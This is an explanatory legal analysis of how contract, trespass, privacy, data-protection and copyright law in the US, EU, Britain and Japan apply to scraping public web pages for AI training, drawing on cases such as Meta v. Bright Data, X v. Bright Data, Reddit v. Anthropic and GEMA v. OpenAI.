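Before the settlement, LinkedIn won judgment against hiQ for breach of contract over fake accounts. Other site owners now bring contract claims too, often with claims for trespass, unjust enrichment or interference with contract. These are all state-law claims, and a developer could lose on them even if it opened only public pages and its training was fair use. They may therefore restrict AI training more than the CFAA does. Their main weakness is that federal law can preempt them.

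### How a visitor agrees to a website's terms

A person who registers for an account and clicks a button next to a link to the terms has usually agreed to them. Lawyers call this a click-wrap contract. Many site owners also claim a browser-wrap contract with anyone who merely visits, often through small print at the bottom of the page.

In *Order Dismissing Complaint* (2024), Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California explained when browser-wrap terms bind a visitor. X Corp., which owns the social network X, had sued the scraping company Bright Data. If a visitor didn't actually know about the terms, the site must have given reasonably conspicuous notice of them, and the visitor must have unambiguously shown agreement, such as by checking a box. Even a sign-up page can fail this test. In August 2026, a federal judge in California found that the chatbot Grok's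 sign-up and chat screens did not give conspicuous enough notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

Professional scrapers get less protection because they usually know the terms. Alsup held that Bright Data had agreed to X's terms by continuing to scrape, whether or not it had closed its X account. The Ninth Circuit has said that courts consistently enforce browser-wrap terms against visitors who knew about them, though it seems strained to infer agreement from a company that denied agreeing.

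A letter from a site owner can therefore matter more in contract law than under the CFAA. If a newspaper writes to an AI developer and quotes its ban on scraping, the letter probably does not make later visits to open pages a CFAA violation, but it does show that the developer knew the terms. If a developer takes the newspaper's articles from Common Crawl without visiting the newspaper's site, the newspaper would struggle to show that the two had a contract.

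### Logged-out scraping in *Meta v. Bright Data*

Bright Data sells scraping tools and datasets, including one of 615 million Instagram records for $860,000. It also had Facebook and Instagram accounts that it used for advertising. In late 2022 Meta demanded that it stop scraping. Bright Data's chief executive replied that the company had closed its accounts and rejected Meta's terms "in any context for any reason", and it kept scraping pages visible without logging in. Meta sued in January 2023.

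Judge Chen, who had also presided over *hiQ*, ruled for Bright Data a year later in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Meta's Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2024). He found no evidence that Bright Data had scraped while logged in, although Meta could search its own server records. Meta pointed to tools that defeated its CAPTCHAs, but Chen reasoned that getting past a test for bots is different from getting past a login and does not show whether anyone logged in.

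The case then depended on what Meta's terms covered. They governed "your use" of Facebook and Instagram, which Chen read to mean use by account holders while logged in. Visitors couldn't see the terms without starting to register. Meta's help pages said, "You have to create a Facebook account in order to use Facebook", and the terms described personalized feeds and advertising, which require an account. The most damaging fact for Meta was that it had deleted a clause from the 2009 terms that bound visitors "whether or not you are a registered member of Facebook".

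Meta had reasonable arguments too. The ban on automated collection did not mention accounts, and every visit, logged in or not, uses Meta's servers. Chen conceded that some of the wording supported Meta. But where a standard contract remains ambiguous, California courts interpret it against the company that wrote it, particularly if the other side could not negotiate.

Chen also considered a clause in Facebook's terms under which certain sections, including the ban on scraping, "will remain in place" after an account ends. Meta argued that this clause indefinitely barred Bright Data from scraping. Chen noted that, on this reading, a person who deleted an account minutes after opening it would lose for life a freedom that people who had never joined still had. He held that the clause let Meta sue over breaches from before the account closed, and over later sales of data collected in breach,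 but did not cover new scraping by a logged-out visitor. Instagram's terms had no such clause.

This largely answers, at least for Facebook, whether opening an account once binds a company to the site's terms forever. Chen cited the *hiQ* panel's warning about information monopolies in support. But his ruling depended on the wording of Meta's terms, and other sites can write theirs differently. According to *Facebook Drops Anti-Scraping Lawsuit Against Bright Data*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, Meta then dropped the lawsuit and waived its right to appeal, which surprised lawyers who follow scraping. No appeals court will review the decision as a result, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel warned that the decision left many questions unanswered for both sides.

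### Why copyright law defeated X's contract claims

X's terms claimed to bind everyone who viewed the site and banned scraping "in any form, for any purpose" without written consent. Meta had deleted a similar clause from its own terms. Judge Alsup accepted that Bright Data had agreed to X's terms, but he dismissed all of X's claims on May 9, 2024.

He divided X's complaint into two grievances. One was that Bright Data had improperly used X's computers, and the other was that it had copied and sold the posts. He dismissed the claims about computers because X had not described any real harm to them. The claims about copying failed because of preemption, by an argument that runs roughly as follows:

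1. X's users own what they post. They give X a non-exclusive license, which lets X use the posts but gives it no right to stop others from using them.
2. Under the Copyright Act, the right to stop others from copying a work belongs to its copyright owner.
3. X's terms forbid people to copy or sell posts except through the channels X provides, including an interface that it charges for.
4. The same terms apply to hundreds of millions of people, none of whom negotiated them, so in practice the ban works much like a right against the whole world.
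5. If state courts enforced the ban, X would have a copyright owner's power over posts it does not own. Federal law overrides state law that obstructs what Congress intended, so the claims fail.

Alsup found three conflicts between X's scraping ban and the Copyright Act. The ban interfered with the rights of X's users, who had licensed their posts so that X could share them with the world. It left no room for fair use, because people would need X's permission, and usually have to pay, even for copying that the Act allows for free. It also restricted copying of material that copyright doesn't protect, such as user names, likes and very short comments. On this last point he cited *Feist*, the Supreme Court case about telephone listings.

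X could have avoided part of the problem by taking ownership of the posts. Alsup thought it had not because ownership would endanger its protection from liability for what users publish. In his view, X wanted to keep that protection while running its own "private copyright system".

This is conflict preemption, which courts infer from the purpose of a federal statute. The Copyright Act also has an express preemption clause, section 301, which displaces state-law rights "equivalent" to copyright. Alsup preferred conflict preemption because contract rights, even if they are not equivalent to copyright, can undermine it when a company imposes them on everyone.

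Alsup opened his order with the *hiQ* passage on information monopolies and returned to it in his preemption analysis, though he acknowledged that the Ninth Circuit had not ruled on preemption in this setting. The passage has arguably influenced contract law more than hacking law. Skadden's *District Court Adopts Broad View* (2024) advised that Alsup's decision could have significant implications for companies that rely on their terms to prohibit scraping.

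X tried again, but in November 2024 Judge Alsup of the US District Court for the Northern District of California again rejected its claims about copying in *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*. X had added that it did not claim copyright in its users' posts, and he thought this only confirmed the problem with those claims. He compared X to a historian who fills a book with other people's quotations and raw facts. If a second historian takes only the quotations and facts, the first may feel cheated but has no claim over the copying.

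Alsup did let X proceed with its access claims, including breach of contract, because the new complaint described harm to X's servers. X also argued that Bright Data's customers would otherwise have paid for X's official interface, and Alsup allowed that theory for the time being. Law360's *X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd* reported in April 2025 that a judge had largely refused to dismiss Bright Data's counterclaims, which accuse X of monopolizing a market for "public-square data".

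Site owners also have difficulty proving damages. Judge Chen let LinkedIn win its contract claim against hiQ without showing measurable harm, but Judge Alsup required X to show that the breach had caused damage. The Ninth Circuit may soon clarify what harm site owners must show in X's case against nonprofits that scraped posts to study hate speech. Law360's *9th Circ. Judges Doubt X's Claims Against Anti-Hate Group* reports that the judges seemed skeptical of X's appeal at oral argument and that one questioned its claim for contract damages.

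Of the three items an AI developer might collect, Alsup's reasoning helps most with the job titles, because they are facts and a platform that hosts profiles doesn't own them. It helps less with the news article, because the newspaper usually owns the copyright, so enforcing its terms would not take control away from another owner. The developer could still argue that a ban on all copying destroys fair use, but that is only one of the three conflicts Alsup identified.

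### The case for enforcing the terms

The usual reply is that copyright binds everyone, while a contract binds only those who agreed to it. The classic statement of this view is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg*, a 1996 Seventh Circuit decision. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings on CD-ROM under a license that prohibited commercial use, and a buyer put the listings online anyway. Copyright did not protect the listings, much as in *Feist*, but the court enforced the license because it was only a bargain between ProCD and its customer.

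The Second Circuit took a different approach in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022). Genius, which publishes song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms of service. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that the Copyright Act preempted its contract claim. *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, recounts the case as background to Alsup's ruling.

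*ProCD* is persuasive for a product that one person buys under a license. It is less persuasive for terms that a platform extends to the whole public, which Alsup distinguished in X's case from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated companies. Even the Seventh Circuit declined to say that labeling something a contract always saves it from preemption. In the platforms' favor, a ban on bots restricts how people collect information but leaves them free to read the page and take notes. A site also has interests that copyright does not cover, such as keeping its servers running and deleting posts when users ask.

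Alsup thought copyright law should not stop a platform from suing to protect its users' privacy. X raised privacy in its second attempt, but he concluded that X was really objecting to lost sales and was content to let others copy the posts "so long as it gets paid".

### *Reddit v. Anthropic*

Reddit's lawsuit against Anthropic, the leading contract case over AI training data, tests these arguments. Reddit sued in San Francisco Superior Court on June 4, 2025, accusing Anthropic of scraping users' posts without permission to train its Claude models. It brought five claims under California law: breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, tortious interference with contract and unfair competition. Reddit did not sue for copyright infringement, and would have had difficulty doing so because its users own their posts. Its separate lawsuit against SerpApi and Perplexity relies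 on section 1201.

Because Reddit sued only under state law, the two companies first fought over which court should hear the case. Anthropic moved it to federal court in July 2025. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shifts Reddit's AI Scraping Lawsuit to Federal Court* (2025), Anthropic argued that most of Reddit's claims were not "qualitatively different" from copyright claims, which only federal courts can decide.

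The federal judge disagreed on March 30, 2026 and sent the case back to state court. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Gets Anthropic AI Scraping Suit Sent Back to State Court* (2026) quotes the judge's reasoning that Reddit's claims arose from "contractual restrictions on the method and purpose of access", harm to its servers, interference with its privacy promises to users, and Anthropic's alleged false statements. None of these is an element of copyright infringement. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2026) summarizes the ruling as holding that the Copyright Act does not preempt Reddit's claims. Crowell & Moring's *Northern District of California Court Holds State Tort and Contract Claims Not* (2026) advised clients that preemption may not shield AI companies from such claims, and that user agreements can be an independent basis for liability.

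That may overstate the ruling's effect. The judge was deciding which court should hear the case, and the state court can decide the preemption defense for itself. Conflict preemption, the theory that defeated X, is also ordinarily a defense, and a defense does not by itself allow a defendant to move a case to federal court. The ruling therefore did not resolve whether conflict preemption applies.

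Anthropic soon raised preemption again, filing a demurrer, California's equivalent of a motion to dismiss, in June 2026. MLex's *Reddit's data-scraping lawsuit against Anthropic preempted by copyright law, Anthropic argues* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that Reddit was asserting rights "equivalent to, but in conflict with," those under the Copyright Act. That argument covers both kinds of preemption. Judge Harold Kahn heard nearly two hours of argument on August 12, according to Daily Journal's *Reddit, Anthropic clash over copyright preemption at demurrer hearing* (2026). Reddit argued that its claims contain additional elements that take them beyond copyright.

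Like X, Reddit licenses the posts it doesn't want scraped to companies that pay, including Google, so Anthropic can argue that Reddit, too, mainly objects to not getting paid. Reddit's best answer is probably its promises to users. If a licensee agrees to remove posts that their authors delete and a scraper doesn't, scraping makes those promises harder to keep, in addition to depriving Reddit of a fee.

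If Reddit wins, a developer could owe damages for training on publicly accessible posts even if the court considers the training fair use. If Anthropic wins on preemption, platforms that don't own their users' posts will have few grounds to sue scrapers other than for bypassing technical barriers or harming their servers.

### LinkedIn's order against ProAPIs and Netswift

Fake accounts make a site owner's case much easier. LinkedIn sued ProAPIs, Netswift and their chief executive in October 2025, alleging that they had created millions of fake accounts to scrape the site constantly. The complaint described hundreds or even thousands of new accounts a day. Smalley reported that LinkedIn usually found and blocked each one within hours, but that an account could have collected hundreds of profiles by then.

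On September 17, 2026, a federal judge in California finalized an agreement under which the two companies must stop scraping, selling and transferring the data, delete what they have and stop using fake accounts. Law360's *LinkedIn Secures Ban On Sweeping Data Scraping Operations* describes the order as a permanent bar on access to the platform. ProAPIs said on its website that it "does not offer tools to scrape LinkedIn", and also that it had agreed to stop scraping. Because the companies settled, no judge had to decide whether LinkedIn's allegations were true.

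The order arose from different facts than *hiQ*, in which bots copied profiles that anyone could open. LinkedIn alleged that ProAPIs and Netswift used logins to collect profiles along with members' posts, comments and reactions. Anyone who registers an account accepts the User Agreement, so LinkedIn did not have to argue that logged-out visitors had agreed to it. False names and repeated blocking also make it hard for a scraper to claim permission, which matters for the CFAA under *Power Ventures*. A developer that scrapes job titles from open profiles has little reason to fear the order as a precedent, but one that registers accounts in bulk to reach posts behind a login is doing much the same thing LinkedIn accused these companies of doing.

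### Trespass and the load on servers

When a site owner sues a scraper for trespass to chattels, the property at issue is the site's servers. The California Supreme Court limited the claim in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), in which a former employee sent mass emails critical of Intel to its staff. Intel lost because the emails had not damaged its computers or deprived it of their use, and the time its staff spent trying to block the emails did not count as harm to the machines.

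Under that rule, a scraper that makes requests at a modest pace does not commit trespass, even if the owner has told it to stop. Alsup relied on *Intel* when he dismissed X's first complaint. He observed that a scraper may burden a server less than a browser, because it can fetch one file while a browser loads dozens.

X's second complaint alleged that scrapers make up only 3 to 5 percent of its total traffic, but 10 to 20 percent at some moments and 99 percent of requests to some parts of the site. It said scrapers request old or obscure material that X does not keep in its cache, the fast storage for popular content, so each request takes more computing work to answer. X said it spends over $100 million a year on extra capacity and still suffers occasional failures. Judge Alsup let the trespass claim proceed. He treated the money spent on extra servers as a measure of how far scraping had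 impaired the original ones, rather than as a cost of keeping scrapers out.

In April 2025 the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported a similar pattern from AI crawlers. It said that its bandwidth for image and video downloads had grown by 50 percent since January 2024, mostly because of automated programs. Bots accounted for about 35 percent of its page views but 65 percent of its most expensive traffic, because they read pages in bulk, including pages people rarely visit. Wikipedia's text is free to reuse under its license, so the complaint about the cost of serving crawlers is separate from copyright.

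Such figures show that crawling can harm a site, but a plaintiff also has to show that a particular defendant caused the harm. X alleged that Bright Data, as an industry leader, was responsible for much of the scraping, and Bright Data did not contest this at that stage. Reddit's trespass claim may be harder to prove. Reddit alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped them, which is very little traffic for a site of that size. In an influential ruling from 2000, a federal judge in California stopped an auction-search company from crawling eBay about 100,000 times a day, partly because others might follow. That was before *Intel*, and California courts now require more than a fear that others will do the same.

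A developer faces little risk of a trespass claim if its crawler limits its speed and avoids small sites at busy times, but it could face one if the crawler sends requests as fast as the server will answer, even for pages it may open under *hiQ*.

### Unjust enrichment and trade secrets

Unjust enrichment is a claim that someone has kept a benefit that in fairness belongs to another. In cases over AI training, federal judges have mostly held that copyright law preempts the claim, because the developer's gain came from copying. In December 2025, Judge Stein dismissed Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI over the use of its articles for training, a ruling that Sookman (2025) says confirmed earlier ones. Judge Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims against SerpApi and Perplexity as preempted, according to Mealey's *Judge* (2026). The federal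 judge in Reddit's case against Anthropic reached the opposite result, apparently because Reddit had based the claim on broken conditions on access as well as copying.

Trade secret law gives database owners another possible claim, though a narrow one. A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret, so a public web page cannot be one. But in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, held that a database might be a trade secret even if the public can look up every entry in it.

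Compulife maintains a database of life insurance premiums, and anyone could get individual quotes from it for free on a website. Competitors hired someone who used a bot to request quotes for every combination of personal details in two zip codes, and collected more than 43 million in a few days. The Eleventh Circuit agreed with the trial judge that individual public quotes could not be secrets, but said that taking enough of them could amount to taking the database itself. It also thought that using a bot to collect far more quotes than a person could, even from a public site, might count as improper means. It sent the case back for a new decision, which Compulife won, and upheld the trade secret ruling in 2024.

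The reasoning in *Compulife* is hard to reconcile with *hiQ*, where it made no difference that software was doing the visiting. But the two courts applied different laws, and nothing in the CFAA prevents a state from protecting a secret database. Few sites whose content is used for AI training could rely on the ruling. A newspaper wants people to find all its articles, and a social network that lets search engines index its open profiles would struggle to call the collection secret. A developer that crawls millions of sites for ordinary pages faces little risk under *Compulife*, but one that queries a commercial database until it has reassembled most of the contents is doing almost exactly what Compulife's competitors did.

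## Privacy law and the law of other countries

LinkedIn, X and Reddit have argued that scraping harms their users' privacy. The users were not parties to those lawsuits, so no judge had to decide what people can do when a developer copies pages about them. That depends on privacy statutes, which differ widely between states and countries. Copyright law also differs between countries, and the European Union and Japan have exceptions for automated text analysis that US law lacks.

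### What the Ninth Circuit said about public profiles

In *hiQ*, privacy was only one of LinkedIn's arguments against the injunction. Judge Chen had observed that members who make a profile public do not necessarily want third parties to use the data "for all purposes". The Ninth Circuit saw some merit in LinkedIn's concern but doubted that members expected privacy in open profiles, partly because LinkedIn's privacy policy told them not to post personal data they would not want to be public. Subscribers to some LinkedIn services could also export names, job titles and locations from public profiles. About 20 percent of active members who updated their profiles in the year to July 2017 had chosen not to notify their contacts, but the judges thought many of them may have wanted to avoid annoying people.

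The judges accepted that some members might keep a privacy interest in a public profile, but they weighed hiQ's interests against LinkedIn's, not the members'. No member had sued, and the judges did not apply any privacy statute. They also reasoned that members clearly wanted others to use their profiles commercially, for example to hire them, which is quite different from training a language model.

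The panel's doubt could still help a developer sued in California for intrusion, the common-law claim against prying into private matters. The person suing has to show a reasonable expectation of privacy, which is difficult for a page they opened to everyone.

### State privacy statutes and public information

About twenty states have general consumer privacy statutes, which typically exempt "publicly available" information. California's exemption covers government records and information that a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public or that came from widely distributed media. Virginia's is similar but does not apply if the person restricted the information to a specific audience.

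These statutes therefore usually don't cover job titles on open profiles, but they do cover a post that only the author's friends can see. A post that any registered user can read is harder to classify, as it is under the CFAA, because a site that lets anyone register does little to limit who can read it.

The exemption does not cover everything on the internet. Medical records that someone else leaks onto an open page are not exempt, because the person they describe did not make them public. California also excludes from the exemption biometric information that a business collects without the person's knowledge. Since 2025, its statute has specified that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, so a model that has memorized non-exempt data may itself be regulated. But individuals can sue under the statute only over certain data breaches, and state officials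 enforce the rest.

### Illinois and Clearview AI

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) has no general exemption for information that people have made public. It regulates the collection, possession, disclosure and sale of identifiers such as fingerprints, voiceprints and face scans, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). A company needs a person's written consent before collecting these identifiers, and people can sue for fixed damages of $1,000 or $5,000 without proving a loss. Photographs are not biometric identifiers under the statute, but courts have applied it to face scans that companies make from photographs.

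Clearview AI runs what it calls "a search engine for faces". It scrapes photographs from public websites, including social media, and uses AI to turn each face into a set of measurements. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the sites they came from. Lawsuits followed a New York Times exposé in January 2020. Clearview argued that the First Amendment protected its use of public photographs, but an Illinois judge refused to dismiss the American Civil Liberties Union's lawsuit.

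Clearview settled with the ACLU in May 2022. It accepted a permanent court order that bars it from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with BIPA, and it had to set up an opt-out program for Illinois residents. Its customers are now government agencies and their contractors.

A separate class action covered everyone in the United States whose face was in the database. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the settlement promised the class the value of a 23 percent stake in the company if it went public or was sold. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit threw out the settlement in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* because nobody from the one-share group had represented it in dividing the money. It did not object in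 principle to the equity stake or the lack of a new injunction, and it sent the case back to the trial court.

The unequal shares reflect how much the claims depend on Illinois law. The plaintiffs alleged that Clearview had scraped and analyzed photographs already open to the public, not that it had hacked anything. Under *hiQ*'s reasoning, that access was probably lawful. The Seventh Circuit called the nationwide unjust enrichment claim speculative. It also agreed with the trial judge that the California, New York and Virginia claims were an awkward fit because none of those states' laws specifically targeted biometric data. According to the National Law Review, the trial judge also noted that BIPA does not apply outside Illinois.

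The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) poses little risk to a developer that trains a language model on text. The risk is greater for a developer that extracts face or voice measurements from public videos, although the potential damages have fallen. In April 2026 the Seventh Circuit held that a 2024 amendment, which limits damages to one recovery per person instead of one per scan, applies to cases that were already pending.

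### Privacy lawsuits over AI training

US privacy suits over scraping for AI training have so far gone badly for the plaintiffs. In 2023, lawyers filed class actions in San Francisco accusing OpenAI and Google of taking personal information from the internet. In May 2024, Judge Chhabria dismissed one against OpenAI, criticizing the complaint for its length and for raising policy grievances that a court could not resolve. Two weeks later, Judge Martínez-Olguín dismissed the suit against Google because its complaint was also too long and confused. Both judges let the plaintiffs try again, and those suing Google then brought only copyright claims.

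Neither judge decided whether scraping open pages for training invades anyone's privacy, and no federal appeals court appears to have done so. A future plaintiff would have to identify particular information about themselves in the training data, show that it was not already public in the legal sense, and explain how the training harmed them. This will be easier if a model outputs private information than if a developer only trained a model on it.

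### European data protection law

In the European Union, personal information remains protected after a person publishes it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, and a company needs a legal basis to collect or store it, such as the person's consent or the company's own "legitimate interests". The GDPR therefore covers the job title on a public profile, even though that is the easiest item for a developer to use under US copyright law. The GDPR can also apply to companies outside the EU, for example if they offer services to people in the EU.

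The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted a draft position on scraping for AI in July 2026. In the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), the regulators reject the idea that people consent to scraping by putting information on an open page. A missing robots.txt file is not consent either. Since developers can hardly ask millions of strangers, the EDPB expects them to rely mostly on legitimate interests, which requires them to meet three conditions:

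1. The interest is lawful, clearly stated and real. Developing a conversational assistant can qualify.
2. The personal data is necessary for it, with no equally effective and less intrusive alternative. Narrowing the collection, instead of scraping a wide part of the internet, may be crucial here.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the developer's.

Public accessibility matters mainly to the third condition, because it affects what people can reasonably expect. People who post on an open platform that warns users about scraping and does not prohibit it can expect AI developers to collect their posts. They can't reasonably expect this if the platform uses robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and tells users that it doesn't allow AI training on their data. The EDPB also wants developers to exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, and suggests leaving out posts behind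 a login. A robots.txt instruction, which Judge Stein compared to a sign on a lawn, therefore carries weight in Europe as part of a balancing test.

Two of the EDPB's examples show how the test might apply. A company that collects public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator, without any measures to protect the data or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interests. A developer of a text model generally can if it uses only freely accessible pages that the people concerned clearly made public, leaves out works whose owners have opted out, limits memorization, publishes its sources and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights. Few developers with a broad crawl could meet all these conditions, because open pages contain a lot of information that people have posted about others.

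Information about health, political opinions or sexual orientation has stronger protection, and using it is illegal unless a specific exception applies. A crawler will inevitably collect some of this information. The EDPB thinks a 2019 EU judgment about search engines may excuse incidental collection if the developer has taken steps to prevent it, but wants developers to assess this case by case.

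Unlike the CFAA, the GDPR makes a developer that trains on someone else's archive responsible for its own use of the data. The developer must tell people about the processing, although a public notice may be enough if contacting them individually would take disproportionate effort. A public notice would not be enough for a developer that scraped a 5,000-member discussion group, including the members' names and email addresses.

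The EDPB took comments on the draft until October 30, 2026, and Reed Smith did not expect a final version before the end of the year. Zyte's *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* objects that the draft would turn robots.txt, a 30-year-old technical standard, into a legal barrier and create "accidental monopolies". Zyte sells scraping services, but its objection is close to the Ninth Circuit's concern in *hiQ*. The objection has some force, because a platform's owner sets the robots.txt file and may care more about selling the posts than about protecting the people who wrote them.

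European courts and regulators have not banned all AI training on public data. In May 2025 an appeals court in Cologne refused to block Meta from training on adult users' public Facebook and Instagram posts, finding after a provisional review that Meta could rely on legitimate interests. Regulators have been much harder on Clearview. The French, Italian and Greek authorities each fined it 20 million euros in 2022, and the Dutch authority fined it 30.5 million euros in 2024.

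They also distinguish public posts from private messages. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large US technology companies for the EU, announced on December 4, 2026 that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026) calls such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR.

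Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. Its regulator published expectations for AI developers on October 8, 2026. In *Mind the gap*, Jameson found them broadly in line with the EDPB's, with differences in practical detail, documentation and the treatment of sensitive data.

### The EU's copyright exception and the right to opt out

US courts decide case by case whether copying for training is fair use. The EU's 2019 copyright directive instead contains two specific exceptions for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis that looks for patterns in text and data. One lets research organizations and institutions such as libraries copy works for scientific research, and copyright owners cannot opt out of it. The other, Article 4, is open to everyone, including companies.

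Article 4 only permits copying works that are "lawfully accessible". According to the directive's introductory recitals, this includes content that is freely available online, so the openly readable news article qualifies. But if the newspaper reserves its rights, a company needs a license to copy the article. Reservations for online works should be machine-readable. The EU's AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice promise to follow robots.txt.

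Article 4 dates from 2019, before chatbots, and some publishers argue that it does not cover generative AI. The EU's highest court may settle this in *Like Company v. Google*. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, accused Google of training its Gemini models on the sites' articles and reproducing them in Gemini's answers. On November 3, 2026, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the judges, published a non-binding opinion. According to the summary in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he advised the Court not to answer the questions about training, because there was no evidence that Google had trained on the articles. But he added that, as a rule, the text and data mining exception permits training.

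Szpunar was less favorable to chatbots that fetch articles to answer questions. He thought the publisher's rights could depend on whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for example by getting around a paywall, and on whether the answer reuses so much of the article's recognizable wording that the user no longer needs the original. Facts alone remain free to use, as in *Feist*. The judges have yet to rule, and their decision will bind courts throughout the EU.

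### The LAION and GEMA rulings in Germany

The German nonprofit LAION published a dataset of links to billions of images, with descriptions, which developers used to train image generators. To check whether the descriptions matched the images, LAION downloaded them, including one by the photographer Robert Kneschke from a stock photo agency's website. The agency's terms prohibited automated copying, and Kneschke sued LAION.

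The Hamburg Regional Court ruled for LAION in September 2024. Revera's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* notes that the court relied on the research exception and left the commercial one open. The court suggested, though, that a ban in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, since modern AI can read it. In December 2025 the Hamburg appeals court also ruled for LAION, and held that the commercial exception in Article 4 covered the copying too, because software in 2021 could not reliably have understood the agency's written ban. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice. A publisher that relies on a ban written in its terms is therefore taking a risk, at least over older scraping.

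Both Hamburg rulings concern the building of a dataset, while *GEMA v. OpenAI*, decided by the Munich Regional Court, concerns what a model retains. GEMA, which manages rights for songwriters, showed that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple prompts. On November 11, 2025, the court ruled largely for GEMA. It held that the models' weights contained copies of the lyrics, and that the text and data mining exception did not cover these copies because storing a whole song is not analyzing it. It also held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the output. OpenAI disagreed with the ruling, which was not final.

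The *GEMA* ruling does not rule out training that produces no memorized text. But it gives developers in Germany a strong reason to remove duplicates from their training data and test their models for memorization, even if the lyrics were publicly accessible.

### Britain and Japan

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached a nearly opposite conclusion about model weights. Getty Images sued Stability AI, whose image generator Stable Diffusion was trained partly on photographs from Getty's websites. Getty dropped its claim about the training during the trial because it could not show that any of it took place in Britain. It then argued that the finished model was an infringing copy that Stability had brought into the country. The judge rejected this, finding that the model's weights did not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim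 over generated images that showed its watermark.

The outcome differed from Munich's partly because GEMA had shown lyrics coming out of the model, while Getty did not claim that the weights contained its photographs. Getty took the ruling on the weights to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* warns that the appeal will leave questions open, including whether training in Britain on scraped works infringes copyright, since Getty withdrew that claim.

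British copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, but it covers only non-commercial research by someone with lawful access. A company that trains a commercial model in Britain on a publicly accessible news article would probably need a license. In December 2024 the government proposed an exception with an opt-out for copyright holders, similar to the EU's. Musicians, writers and publishers objected strongly, and in March 2026 the government said it no longer had a preferred option.

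Japan has one of the most permissive rules. Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act, in force since 2019, allows people to use a work for data analysis, or for any other purpose that does not involve enjoying the thoughts or feelings it expresses. Commercial developers can rely on it, and copyright owners have no right to opt out. The main limit is that the use must not unreasonably harm their interests.

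Japan's exception is narrower than its reputation suggests. In 2024 the country's Agency for Cultural Affairs said the exception doesn't cover a developer that trains a model partly to reproduce the creative expression in particular works. Copying a database that its owner sells for data analysis could count as unreasonable harm. Three Japanese newspapers, Yomiuri, Nikkei and Asahi, sued Perplexity in Tokyo in 2025, but mainly over copying articles to answer users' questions rather than to train models.

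### Where it matters that anyone can open the page

In *hiQ*, the fact that anyone could open the profiles nearly decided the CFAA question. Other laws give that fact very different weight.

| Law | Does it matter that the page is open? | What else matters |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA, in the Ninth Circuit | Yes, it probably rules out a violation | Little, if no login is involved |
| State consumer privacy statutes | Yes, an exemption usually applies | Who made the information public |
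| Illinois's BIPA | No | Written consent |
| GDPR | Somewhat, as one factor | A legal basis and safeguards |
| EU text and data mining exception | Yes, it helps meet a condition | Whether the owner opted out |
| UK copyright exception | Only for non-commercial research | The purpose of the analysis |
| Japan's Article 30-4 | Not expressly | The purpose and the harm to the owner |

The EU's exception for commercial data mining is the closest to *hiQ*, because a developer must have lawful access to use it. But the two differ when the owner of a public page objects. LinkedIn's letter to hiQ probably did not make scraping its public pages a violation of the CFAA. Under the EU rule, a newspaper in Paris can end a company's right to mine its public pages by adding a short machine-readable objection to its site.

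A developer can avoid some of these rules by choosing where to train. Copyright law generally applies where the copying happens, which is why Getty had to drop its training claim. The EU has tried to limit this. According to a recital in the AI Act, companies that offer models in the EU should respect opt-outs wherever they trained the models, but recitals are not binding on their own.
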